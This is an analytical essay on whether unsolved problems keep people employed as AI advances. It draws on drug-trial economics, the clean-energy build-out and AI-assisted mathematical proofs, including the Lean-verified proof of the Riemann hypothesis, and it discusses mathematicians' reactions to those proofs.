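| Stage | Years | Cost of one project | Success rate | Cost per approved drug | Who does the work |
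|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | $14m | 51% | $219m | Biologists and chemists, increasingly with AI |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 | $5m | 69% | $62m | Laboratory scientists and technicians |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | $15m | 54% | $128m | Doctors and nurses in specialist units |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | $40m | 34% | $185m | Hospital staff and trial managers |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | $150m | 70% | $235m | The same, at many more hospitals |
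| Application and review | 1.5 | $40m | 91% | $44m | Statisticians, writers and regulators |

At these rates, only about 12 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar figure, 10 per cent, as the usual benchmark.

If discovery took no time, the whole path would shrink by a third, from 13.5 years to 9. Rentosertib's path would shrink by less, because AI had already shortened its discovery. Without those 18 months, it would still take more than nine years.

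This gain would also come only once. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year and 12 succeed. With instant discovery, patients would get each new drug four and a half years earlier, but there would still be 12 new drugs a year unless companies ran more trials. If the success rate in Phase 2 doubled to 68 per cent instead, there would be 23 a year.

The comparison is closer if companies can spend their savings on developing more drugs. If discovery were free, each approved drug would cost a quarter less, so the same budget would pay for a third more drugs. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would increase the number of drugs by about half, because companies would spend less on drugs that fail. Raising the rate from 34 to 50 per cent would increase the number by only 28 per cent, slightly less than free discovery would. Better success rates therefore matter more than faster discovery if AI can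 improve them a lot.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI has no body, but it can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run.

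Amodei thinks such an AI would still face five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, and thinking harder doesn't make up for that. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws, including the rules on clinical trials, and habits slow the work down. Nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals.

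Even so, he predicts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Since many such discoveries don't depend on each other, AI could work on many at once. He doubts that it could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

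Clinical trials don't change his forecast much. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to detect. Statistics supports him on this. To detect an average benefit d when patients' results typically vary by s, a trial needs roughly

patients per group ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

A trial needs 256 patients in each group if the drug's benefit is a quarter of the usual variation between patients, but only 16 if the benefit is as large as that variation. Amodei points out that the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which worked very well, were ready for use after nine months of development and review.

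Even when a drug has a strong effect, a trial that gave it to 16 people would probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in a hundred. Large benefits can also take years to appear. Amodei acknowledges this delay for drugs against ageing, and hopes for better animal and cell models, "or even simulations", that predict what will happen in people.

### How much research would AI have to take over?

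Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a calculation. He treats research as a list of tasks and combines them with the formula for bottlenecks described earlier. He mostly uses a σ of 0.5, based on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that he carried out with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. He also assumes that machines, buildings and materials account for a third of research spending and researchers for the rest. The most that AI could then speed up progress, for the same spending, is:

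| Work that AI does infinitely well | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines, buildings and materials do now | 1.44 times |
| All of it | 2.25 times |
| All of it, and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| All of it, and 90 per cent of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them. For progress to become ten times faster, AI has to take over about half of what researchers do, however intelligent it is. These figures apply to the short run, and later gains will be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as knowledge accumulates.

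Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because those fields consist almost entirely of thinking. He thinks drug development may speed up only modestly, because so much of it is experiment. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It can find in minutes a shape that could take a laboratory months or years to work out, but it hasn't made drug design as a whole much faster.

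By Eli Lilly's figures, discovery is a quarter of the cost of an approved drug. If AI made discovery unlimited and changed nothing else, the same money would produce at most 1.8 times as much progress under Jones's formula. That is more than the one-third gain calculated above, because in the formula plentiful discovery can make up for some of the testing, for instance by sending better drugs into trials.

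Amodei and Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The AI Amodei describes runs the whole research process, so it would probably pass Jones's threshold of doing half the researchers' tasks. Amodei also writes mainly about basic discoveries such as CRISPR, while Jones's doubts are about turning discoveries into medicines. But Jones adds that living longer depends on beating many diseases at once. Someone saved from cancer by a new drug can still die of heart disease, so the slowest fields would limit the overall gain.

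### What has happened since

The first large comparison of drugs developed with and without AI is mildly encouraging. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Alex Roland, 2026) covers drugs developed by small companies. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI drugs got through Phase 1, a much higher share than for the other drugs. In Phase 2 the AI drugs did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase 3 to judge.

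Roland argues that if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would have failed in Phase 2. This is reasonable, though the sample is small. If every company reached 75 per cent in Phase 1 and the other rates in Eli Lilly's table stayed the same, about 16 of every 100 drugs entering trials would reach the market instead of 12. But Phase 1 mainly tests safety. Phase 2 is where most drugs turn out not to work, and AI has not yet improved the odds there. (Companies designed these drugs several years ago, so the results say little about what the AI of 2026 can do.)

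Drug development as a whole has slowed. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), trials took longer in 2025, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. The total time from first trial to approval matched the longest of the past decade. Roland names slow patient recruitment as an important cause.

### Waiting is not the same as work

A bottleneck creates jobs only if people can ease it by working. More staff would not shorten the year in which the last patient takes rentosertib, so the fact that intelligence can't speed up a trial doesn't mean people will always have work in drug development. This point is hard to see in Jones's model because it assigns every task to either a person or a machine, and waiting isn't a task that either can do.

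A long trial can involve little labour. As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 320 patients makes 15 visits, and each visit takes five hours of staff time, including paperwork. That comes to 24,000 hours, or about 14 people working full-time for a year. Others have to make the pills, inspect the records and manage the trial, but even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would equal 140 people working for one year, in a trial that lasts more than three years.

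Trials also need people as participants. Rentosertib's three main trials will have included 78 healthy volunteers and 391 patients by the time they finish, and the drug could not reach the market without them. The patients, however, could not make a living from taking part.

But some of the delay is not biological. The two trials in patients call for 12 and 52 weeks of treatment, about 15 months out of nearly eleven years. Much of the rest is spent finding patients, raising money, making the drug, getting permission and preparing the next trial. More labour can shorten some of this. Insilico's plan implies that each site will recruit one patient about every four months. Doubling the number of sites from 50 to 100 might cut recruitment from 26 months to 13, if enough patients lived near the new sites.

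The Covid vaccine trials were an extreme case of using more labour to get results sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on more than 43,000 people at about 150 sites, because only a small fraction of them would catch the disease within a few months. The trial was much faster than an ordinary one and took far more staff. A problem can therefore need much more labour when people are in a hurry to solve it.

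### The staff that trials still need

A trial needs somebody to explain the risks to patients and get their consent, take blood, coach them through breathing tests and examine them when they feel unwell. Most of this is ordinary patient care with stricter record-keeping. Doctors also have to decide whether a patient should stop taking the drug, and an independent committee usually watches for signs of harm. These tasks are hard to automate for the same reasons as other hospital work.

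The office work is easier to automate. Staff search medical records for suitable patients, check forms for errors and write reports that run to thousands of pages. *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) found in a small test that software cut the time staff spent screening patients by about 43 per cent. The saving could speed up recruitment if a trial is short of screeners, or reduce the number of staff if it is short of patients, which is more likely for a rare disease like pulmonary fibrosis.

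### Automated laboratories

Much of the physical work before a drug reaches people is moving liquids, running tests and recording results, which robots can do well. *A Mobile Robotic Chemist* (2020), by Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, describes a robot that carried out 688 experiments over eight days in an ordinary laboratory, choosing each batch based on earlier results. Insilico has used its own automated laboratory to study how blocking TNIK affects ageing cells.

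Such laboratories reduce labour more than delay, the opposite of the Covid trials. A robot can replace the technician who feeds a dish of cells, but the cells still take days to grow. Robots save time mainly by working at night and running many experiments side by side. AI also reduces laboratory work without robots when it picks better molecules, so chemists have fewer to make.

In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) contrasts drug development with software, where AI can write, test and revise a program thousands of times without physical experiments. A fully automated laboratory might employ almost no one and still be the slowest part of discovery.

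### Simulated trials

So far, computer models have replaced only parts of clinical trials. The most developed method uses records of earlier patients to predict how each patient would have fared without the drug. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a version from the company Unlearn for Phase 2 and 3 trials. If the predictions have a correlation of r with actual outcomes, a trial needs roughly 1 − r² times the usual number of patients. With r at 0.5, rentosertib's Phase 3 trial could have used 240 patients instead of 320. That would save a quarter of the visits and, at the planned pace, more than six months of recruitment.

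The effect of a new drug is much harder to simulate. Thousands of patients with pulmonary fibrosis have taken a placebo or the standard medicines, so a model has plenty of data to learn from, but almost none had taken a drug that blocks TNIK. Ren and colleagues simulated the loss of TNIK in scar-forming cells, but they also tested the drug in real cells and animals. Insilico has software that predicts whether a trial will succeed, but the company is still running the trial. A model good enough to replace Phase 3 would remove the wait and most of the jobs.

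Until then, cheap discovery could give trial staff more work, because there would be more drugs to test. Insilico alone has nominated 31 candidate drugs, and 13 of them have permission for human trials. If every company did the same, hospitals would need many more research nurses and trial coordinators, much as faster scan reading led to more scans. Industry figures show no sign of this yet, and in most areas of medicine, companies started slightly fewer trials in 2025 than in 2024.

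## The clean-energy build-out: a problem solved largely by making things

Replacing fossil fuels comes first on O'Reilly's list of unsolved problems. It takes a different mix of work from drug development, which needs years of research and very little material. Engineers already have good designs for solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and heat pumps (which warm buildings with electricity instead of gas). Most of the remaining work is to make this equipment in huge numbers, install it and connect it.

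Much work remains. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) reports on the latest outlook from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Demand for fossil fuels falls only slightly in four of the agency's five scenarios, even after this year's oil and gas crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

### Who works in energy

The energy sector employed 76 million people in 2024, or about one worker in fifty worldwide, according to the IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025). Energy employment grew by 2.2 per cent that year, compared with 1.3 per cent for the whole economy. The agency expected growth in energy jobs to slow to 1.3 per cent in 2025.

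Many of these people do not work on the climate problem, and customers also pay for work that makes it worse. The total includes 18.4 million people who supply coal, oil and gas, and 17.5 million who make vehicles, most of which still burn petrol or diesel. Coal supply has added about 470,000 jobs since 2019, largely because India and Indonesia opened new mines and demand for coal rose in China.

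Electricity is the part of the sector that has grown most. It employs 22.6 million people, who divide up as follows:

| Work in the power sector, 2024 | Jobs (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building and installing power plants, grids and batteries | 7.3 | 32% |
| Manufacturing equipment | 3.5 | 15% |
| Engineering, maintenance, grid operation and other services | 9.4 | 41% |
| Wholesale and transport | 2.5 | 11% |

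Nearly half of these people make or build things, compared with at most 18 per cent of working Americans. In solar power the share is about two thirds, with 21 per cent of workers in manufacturing and 46 per cent in installation.

In American statistics, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NAICS Supersectors*, all this building counts as goods production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis classes utilities as services. An electrician who puts up a power line for a building contractor is therefore counted as producing goods, while one who repairs the same line for the power company is counted as providing a service.

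O'Reilly's division between making goods and solving problems fits a nurse's work but not a solar panel installer's, because making and installing the panels is how the problem gets solved. Machines that could make and install all the goods would do a large part of the work of replacing fossil fuels.

A defender of O'Reilly could reply that building sites are much harder to automate than factories, and many are. An electrician in an old house may find three generations of wiring behind one wall and has to work out which cables are live before touching anything. But this work is hard to automate because every house is different, and it would be just as hard if its only purpose were to add a second television socket.

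### Too few electricians

For now, the build-out needs people. About 60 per cent of the 400 or more energy companies the IEA surveyed had trouble hiring because of labour and skill shortages. Electricians, line workers, solar installers, pipefitters, welders and heating installers are among the hardest to find. In rich countries, the sector has 2.4 workers within ten years of retirement for every worker under 25. Two of every three people it hires between now and 2035 will replace someone who retires.

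The IEA thinks today's AI does little to relieve these shortages. Companies expect it to help mostly with administration and with running their systems, but the workers they are short of do manual jobs in construction and maintenance. The agency was describing how companies were using AI in 2025, so its view is not evidence about what robots will be able to do in ten years.

In the bottleneck model, workers this scarce should be getting large pay rises. Two fifths of the companies said they had raised their salary offers, but pay in renewable energy rose by only 0.8 per cent in 2025, and many of the most sought-after trades still earn less than the global average wage. A quarter of the companies with shortages said they couldn't offer competitive pay. Part of the shortage therefore exists because too few people are willing to do the work at the current wage.

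Most of the rest comes from a lack of training. South Africa regularly lists electricians and welders as scarce, although its unemployment rate is among the highest in the world. Displaced workers can't move straight into these jobs without training, but the IEA estimates that training enough people would cost an extra $2.6 billion a year worldwide, less than 0.1 per cent of what governments spend on education.

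### Robots on solar farms

A large solar farm is more like a factory than an old house, with hundreds of thousands of identical panels in straight rows, usually on open ground. Machines guided by satellite positioning can already drive the steel posts into the ground, and others lift the panels into place. The American power company AES announced one of these panel-lifting machines, Maximo, in 2024. It uses cameras to find where the next panel goes and an arm to put it there, which spares the crew most of the heavy lifting. AES said Maximo could install panels in half the time and at half the cost of ordinary methods. That is the company's own figure for one stage of the work, and people still have to prepare the site and wire the panels together.

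Cheaper installation will lead to more solar farms, but probably not enough to keep all the installers busy. Suppose the labour of mounting panels is a tenth of the cost of a farm, and robots halve the labour needed. The farm then costs 5 per cent less. Even if buyers responded strongly and ordered 10 per cent more panels, the work would need only 55 per cent as many people as before (half the labour per panel, times 1.1). Reading time is a much larger share of the cost of a radiologist's service, so faster reading can increase demand more.

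The solar industry as a whole is already installing more capacity per worker. By the IEA's count, the world added 540 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, 30 per cent more than in 2023, while solar employment grew by about 7 per cent to 5 million. New capacity per worker therefore rose by roughly a fifth. In *Renewables Jobs See First Slowdown Amid Global Deployment Growth* (2026), the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) reports the same pattern across all renewables. Installations reached a record in 2024, but jobs grew by only 2.3 per cent, to 16.6 million.

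Automation explains only part of the slowdown in renewable energy job growth. Mercom India's *Renewable Energy Jobs Hit Record, But Growth Slows Amid Automation* also lists higher productivity and economies of scale as causes. tED Magazine's *IRENA Publishes 2025 Renewable Energy and Jobs Review* adds that factories had more capacity than they could use, and that overloaded grids sometimes couldn't take the power renewable plants produced.

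IRENA and the IEA disagree about whether solar employment is rising or falling in China, by far the largest employer. IRENA estimates that it fell from 4.59 million to 4.2 million, as Power Peak Digest reports, while the IEA estimates that it grew by more than 200,000 to about 3 million. Estimates of how many people work in solar power are evidently rough, but both agencies find that capacity is growing faster than jobs.

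Changing how work is done can save more labour than using robots. Rooftop and other small systems make up 43 per cent of the world's solar capacity but two thirds of solar jobs, because every roof needs its own design, permit and sales visit. Per megawatt, they take nearly three times as many workers as large solar farms. If all the world's solar capacity had been in large farms, these proportions suggest the industry would need about 40 per cent fewer people. Rooftop systems do have advantages, such as needing no extra land.

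Automation is replacing some grid jobs while construction adds others. Smart meters have reduced the need for meter readers, and drones are taking over routine inspections that technicians used to do on foot. The share of transmission and distribution jobs in operation and maintenance fell from 59 to 56 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Total grid employment still grew by 2.6 per cent in 2024 because countries were building many new lines.

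Construction jobs also end when the construction does. A finished solar farm needs people to clean and inspect it, and to replace the panels after a few decades, but far fewer than were needed to build it. This is one problem the world could largely solve, and Hanauer's promise of work applies only while the problem remains.

### AI and the design work

Some of the build-out is intellectual work, and AI has begun to speed it up. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so better forecasts let grid operators keep fewer gas plants running in reserve. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts started using an AI model alongside its conventional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent better on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

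Automation has saved more time in grid planning. Before a new power plant can connect, engineers have to simulate whether its output would overload lines elsewhere and work out which upgrades would prevent that. In the United States, thousands of projects are waiting for such studies. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, tested software that automates them. In 2025 it reported that the software had taken 10 days to reproduce a study that originally took nearly two years.

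AI can also propose new materials, such as those for batteries. Microsoft's MatterGen, described in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystal structures to match a property the user specifies. Microsoft's researchers asked for a certain stiffness, and a laboratory in Shenzhen made one of the suggested materials, which came within about 20 per cent of the target. This is a success for the method, but a new battery material also has to last through thousands of charges and be cheap to make by the tonne, and somebody has to build a factory to produce it.

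The physical bottleneck remains. A 10-day grid study gets a solar farm to the next stage sooner, but the farm may then need a transformer. Transformer prices have nearly doubled since 2018, and the IEA says workers who specialise in making such equipment are in short supply. Faster planning could therefore increase demand for people who build things, at least until machines can do more of the building.

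### When more workers would not help

Much of the delay comes from permits, finance and politics. SunZia is a transmission line of about 550 miles that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and began building it in 2023. They spent most of that time on permits, route changes and disputes about land and wildlife.

Labour can shorten part of such a wait. If applications are delayed because an agency has too few reviewers, the agency can hire more or use AI to check the documents, as some energy companies already do. But having more officials read objections will not change the minds of landowners who don't want pylons on their land. Skilled negotiators, money or a different route might help.

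Political decisions can stop the work. In early 2025 an American executive order paused federal leasing and permitting for wind farms, and developers including RWE and Vineyard Offshore announced layoffs. The climate problem was as serious as before, and these companies had workers and designs but lacked permission.

A lack of investment also limits the build-out. Africa has strong sun and many people without electricity, but many of its countries struggle to attract investment. The world now spends 40 cents on grids for every dollar it spends on new power plants, down from 60 cents in 2016. Adding workers to a project that lenders consider too risky only makes it more expensive.

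Permits and finance, like a year-long drug trial, can slow progress without creating much work for anyone. Unlike the time lungs take to heal, permit delays depend on rules that a government can change quickly if enough people agree.

### Who pays for the solution

A problem creates paid work only if someone will pay to have it solved. When useful work goes undone "in a world full of wants", as Keynes put it, O'Reilly mostly blames companies and financial markets for rewarding the wrong things. Carbon emissions are a harder case, because even a well-run company with patient shareholders may have no reason to stop them.

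Suppose a factory heats its water with a gas boiler that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Heat pumps could do the same job but would cost £60,000 a year more, counting both the installers' wages and the savings on gas. Suppose also that each tonne of carbon dioxide does £100 of damage, through floods, heat and lost crops, mostly to people in other places and later decades. Switching would prevent £100,000 of damage a year for £60,000, so it is worth doing. But the factory's owner would pay the whole cost and get almost none of the benefit, so the owner keeps the boiler and doesn't hire the installers.

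Economists call such damage an externality. A larger externality doesn't help the installers. If each tonne did £1,000 of damage, the need for heat pumps would be ten times as great, but the owner's costs would be the same.

A tax of more than £60 a tonne, or a subsidy of just over £60,000 a year, would make the switch worthwhile for the owner. At a tax of £50 a tonne, the owner would keep the boiler unless automation had cut the additional cost of heat pumps to, say, £40,000 a year. In that case, machines that replaced some of the labour would create work for the remaining installers, who would otherwise have had none.

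The IEA's projections show how much employment depends on policy:

| What governments do | Additional energy jobs by 2035 | Change in solar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the policies already in place | 3.4 million | −6% |
| Also carry out the policies they intend | 4.6 million | +14% |
| Cut energy emissions to net zero by 2050 | Nearly 15 million | +66% |

The climate problem is worst in the first row, which has the fewest new jobs. The solar figures in the first two rows are also a productivity forecast, because installed capacity grows roughly fourfold in both.

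The 15 million in the last row is a net figure. By the agency's percentages, the net-zero path would eliminate about 3.7 million jobs in coal supply and 5 million in oil and gas. About two thirds of oil and gas workers have the skills to move elsewhere in the energy sector with some retraining, but fewer coal miners do. Fifteen million jobs are only about 0.4 per cent of world employment, so the build-out would not replace many of the jobs that AI might take from office workers.

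### Jobs that governments create

Governments can pay for the clean-energy build-out. O'Reilly says they should step in where markets fail, and cites the internet, GPS and the Human Genome Project as things public money made possible. He expects rebuilding the energy system to provide a great many well-paid jobs.

The Civilian Conservation Corps shows what public spending can do. In 1933, when about a quarter of American workers had no job, Franklin Roosevelt's government began hiring young men to plant trees, fight forest fires and prevent soil erosion. The corps had about 500,000 members at its peak in 1935. Over nine years it employed some 3 million men, who planted around 3 billion trees. The jobs ended when Congress stopped the funding in 1942, although the country still had plenty of eroded land. By then the war had created other uses for the money and the men.

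India's PM-Surya Ghar programme subsidises rooftop solar panels for households, and the IEA credits it with helping the country's solar workforce grow by about 18 per cent in 2024.

Public money alone does not always get clean-energy work done. In 2020 the British government offered English households £1.5 billion in vouchers for insulation and low-carbon heating, and hoped to support up to 82,500 jobs. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found in 2021 that the scheme would spend only £314 million and support perhaps 5,600 jobs. The government had designed the scheme in a hurry, too few installers had the required certificates, and it closed to new applicants after about six months. Installers had little reason to train people, because the scheme might end before the training was finished.

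Public spending also does more for employment when many people are out of work. Roosevelt's government hired men who would otherwise have been idle. Electricians are scarce today, so a government that pays for heat pumps may simply draw them away from housebuilding until more people have trained. If AI puts large numbers of office workers out of work, conditions could become more like those of 1933, and the case for public hiring would be stronger.

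The chemist Alan Cottey is less confident that governments will act. In *The future of work* (2019), he argues that political responses to ecological damage have been far too weak, and that a job's usefulness has little to do with its pay. He would guarantee everyone the basic necessities instead of trying to create enough paid jobs, and would redefine work as "disciplined useful activity", whether paid or not. Needed work could then go ahead without a customer, but someone would still have to pay for the necessities and for materials such as steel and copper.

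A government that does become the customer has to decide whether it is buying clean energy or employment. If it wants the most clean energy for its money, it will choose large solar farms and the cheapest way of building them, including robots where they work well. If it also wants to employ people, it can subsidise rooftop solar or do without the robots. The workers would earn a wage and produce useful electricity, but the climate problem would not be the reason their labour was needed.

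## Mathematics: when machines solve the problems themselves

Mathematics is a direct test of the premise that solving problems takes human labour. Unlike installing solar panels, it involves almost no physical work, and it has no shortage of problems because most answers lead to new questions. If unsolved problems were enough to keep people in work, mathematicians would have some of the safest jobs.

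In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that people had solved only one of them by the start of 2026. AI has since helped to solve two more. On 8 September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

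### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula predicts 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function:

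ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, even where the sum has no finite value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had hoped since he was a student to work on the problem. In August 2026 the company's AI, Claude, tried the hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new result about the zeta function. Alpöge's timeline with Claude starts on 6 October, about six weeks before the proof was ready.

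Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler relative of the whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, which is the number of times a function is zero at the same point. (The function x² is zero twice at 0.) Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had a plan for combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards a similar setting for the real problem. The ideas from the simplified setting led the two of them to try linking copies of a construction called a theta lift, each of which would do the job of one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

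Claude also supplied technical arguments in an area Alpöge admits he has little mastery of. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So the strategy came largely from a person, while Claude contributed important steps and much of the execution. This account comes from Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude, but readers can know the proof is correct without trusting either of them.

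### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier results. Lean's users finished checking the files on 21 November, while a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read them.

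*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why they were confident. They began by checking the statement, because an error there could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work of formalizing the statement and the theory around it.

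The other checks were mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these checkers took about 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Both men used Claude to help run their checks, but this does not make the checks circular, because the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever starts them.

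Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks.

### A proof with less human guidance

People contributed less to solving the invariant subspace problem. An invariant subspace is a flat space within a larger one that an operation maps into itself, as a globe's rotation does with its axis. The problem is whether every bounded linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics, has such a subspace. (The single point at zero and the whole space don't count.) On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample, so the answer is no.

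*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the paper announcing the counterexample credits it to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The audit ran the Lean version through three checkers, and all accepted it. It also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about the wrong kind of space could have passed every checker without settling the problem.

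The Navier–Stokes problem is harder to classify. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on it at the same time as OpenAI. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that they built on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Even an AI that works alone needs centuries of human mathematics to learn from, but that past work does not give today's mathematicians anything to do.

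### What is left of the job

Finding proofs is only one part of a mathematician's work:

| Task | What machines do now | What people still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Suggest conjectures and find results nobody asked for | Decide which questions matter |
| Finding proofs | Solve some famous problems with little or no help | Supply a strategy, as Alpöge did |
| Checking | Verify formal proofs within hours | Make sure the formal statement is the right one, and referee papers that aren't in Lean |
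| Explaining | Draft papers and guides | Simplify the argument, correct it and connect it to earlier work |
| Teaching | Explain and answer questions | Supervise students, examine them and keep them going |

Machines have lagged most obviously in explaining their proofs, so a mathematician can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still be unable to say why. Alpöge generated a written version of his argument that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and decided not to publish it. Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, has 265 pages and still bases the main inequality on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

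OpenAI's results have a similar problem. The company's write-ups had unclear proofs and incomplete citations, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao announced a public website where specialists can annotate and revise them, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI and science.

Use of AI has also spread quickly in ordinary research. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more open about tools they already used. A disclosure can also cover minor help. The computer scientist William Kretschmer, for example, acknowledges AI help with fact-checking and a bibliography in an essay he wrote himself.

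### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, protested in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A famous problem is useful because people usually have to invent new ideas to solve it. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify those ideas until they fit into a textbook. If companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians may collect true statements without gaining much insight.

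The medallists also think that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them and passed them on. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that working on a problem teaches people things that an answer does not. He recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11, and discovering a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand what his teachers taught him. But he objects to treating understanding as the proper goal for everyone, because many mathematicians, himself included, want above all to solve problems, and the job defended in the declaration is somewhat different from the one they chose.

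Two more replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, calls understanding partly "a luxury", since mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He also asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs but stay bad at understanding.

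The economist Joshua Gans is less sympathetic. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) points out that mathematicians offered prizes for solutions and did not complain when Grigori Perelman solved one of the seven problems in 2002. The comparison is not quite fair, because Perelman understood his own proof, while Alpöge says he has yet to master much of the mathematics around his. Gans is more convincing when he says that people can still work on a solved problem for what they learn, and that they have lost only the incentive.

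### Who would pay for understanding?

The declaration gives people a good reason to do mathematics. If the goal is for people to understand prime numbers, no machine can achieve it for them, just as no machine can get fit on someone's behalf. But people don't usually earn a living by understanding things. Students pay to learn, and universities pay mathematicians because they teach, produce research or bring in grants.

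Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, thinks the profession can solve this itself by giving status, pay and promotion to people who explain what AI has proved. He also expects funding for mathematics to rise, at least for a while, because the subject suddenly matters more. He is right about status, which mathematicians award to each other, but most of the money comes from taxpayers, students and donors, who would have to want the explanations too.

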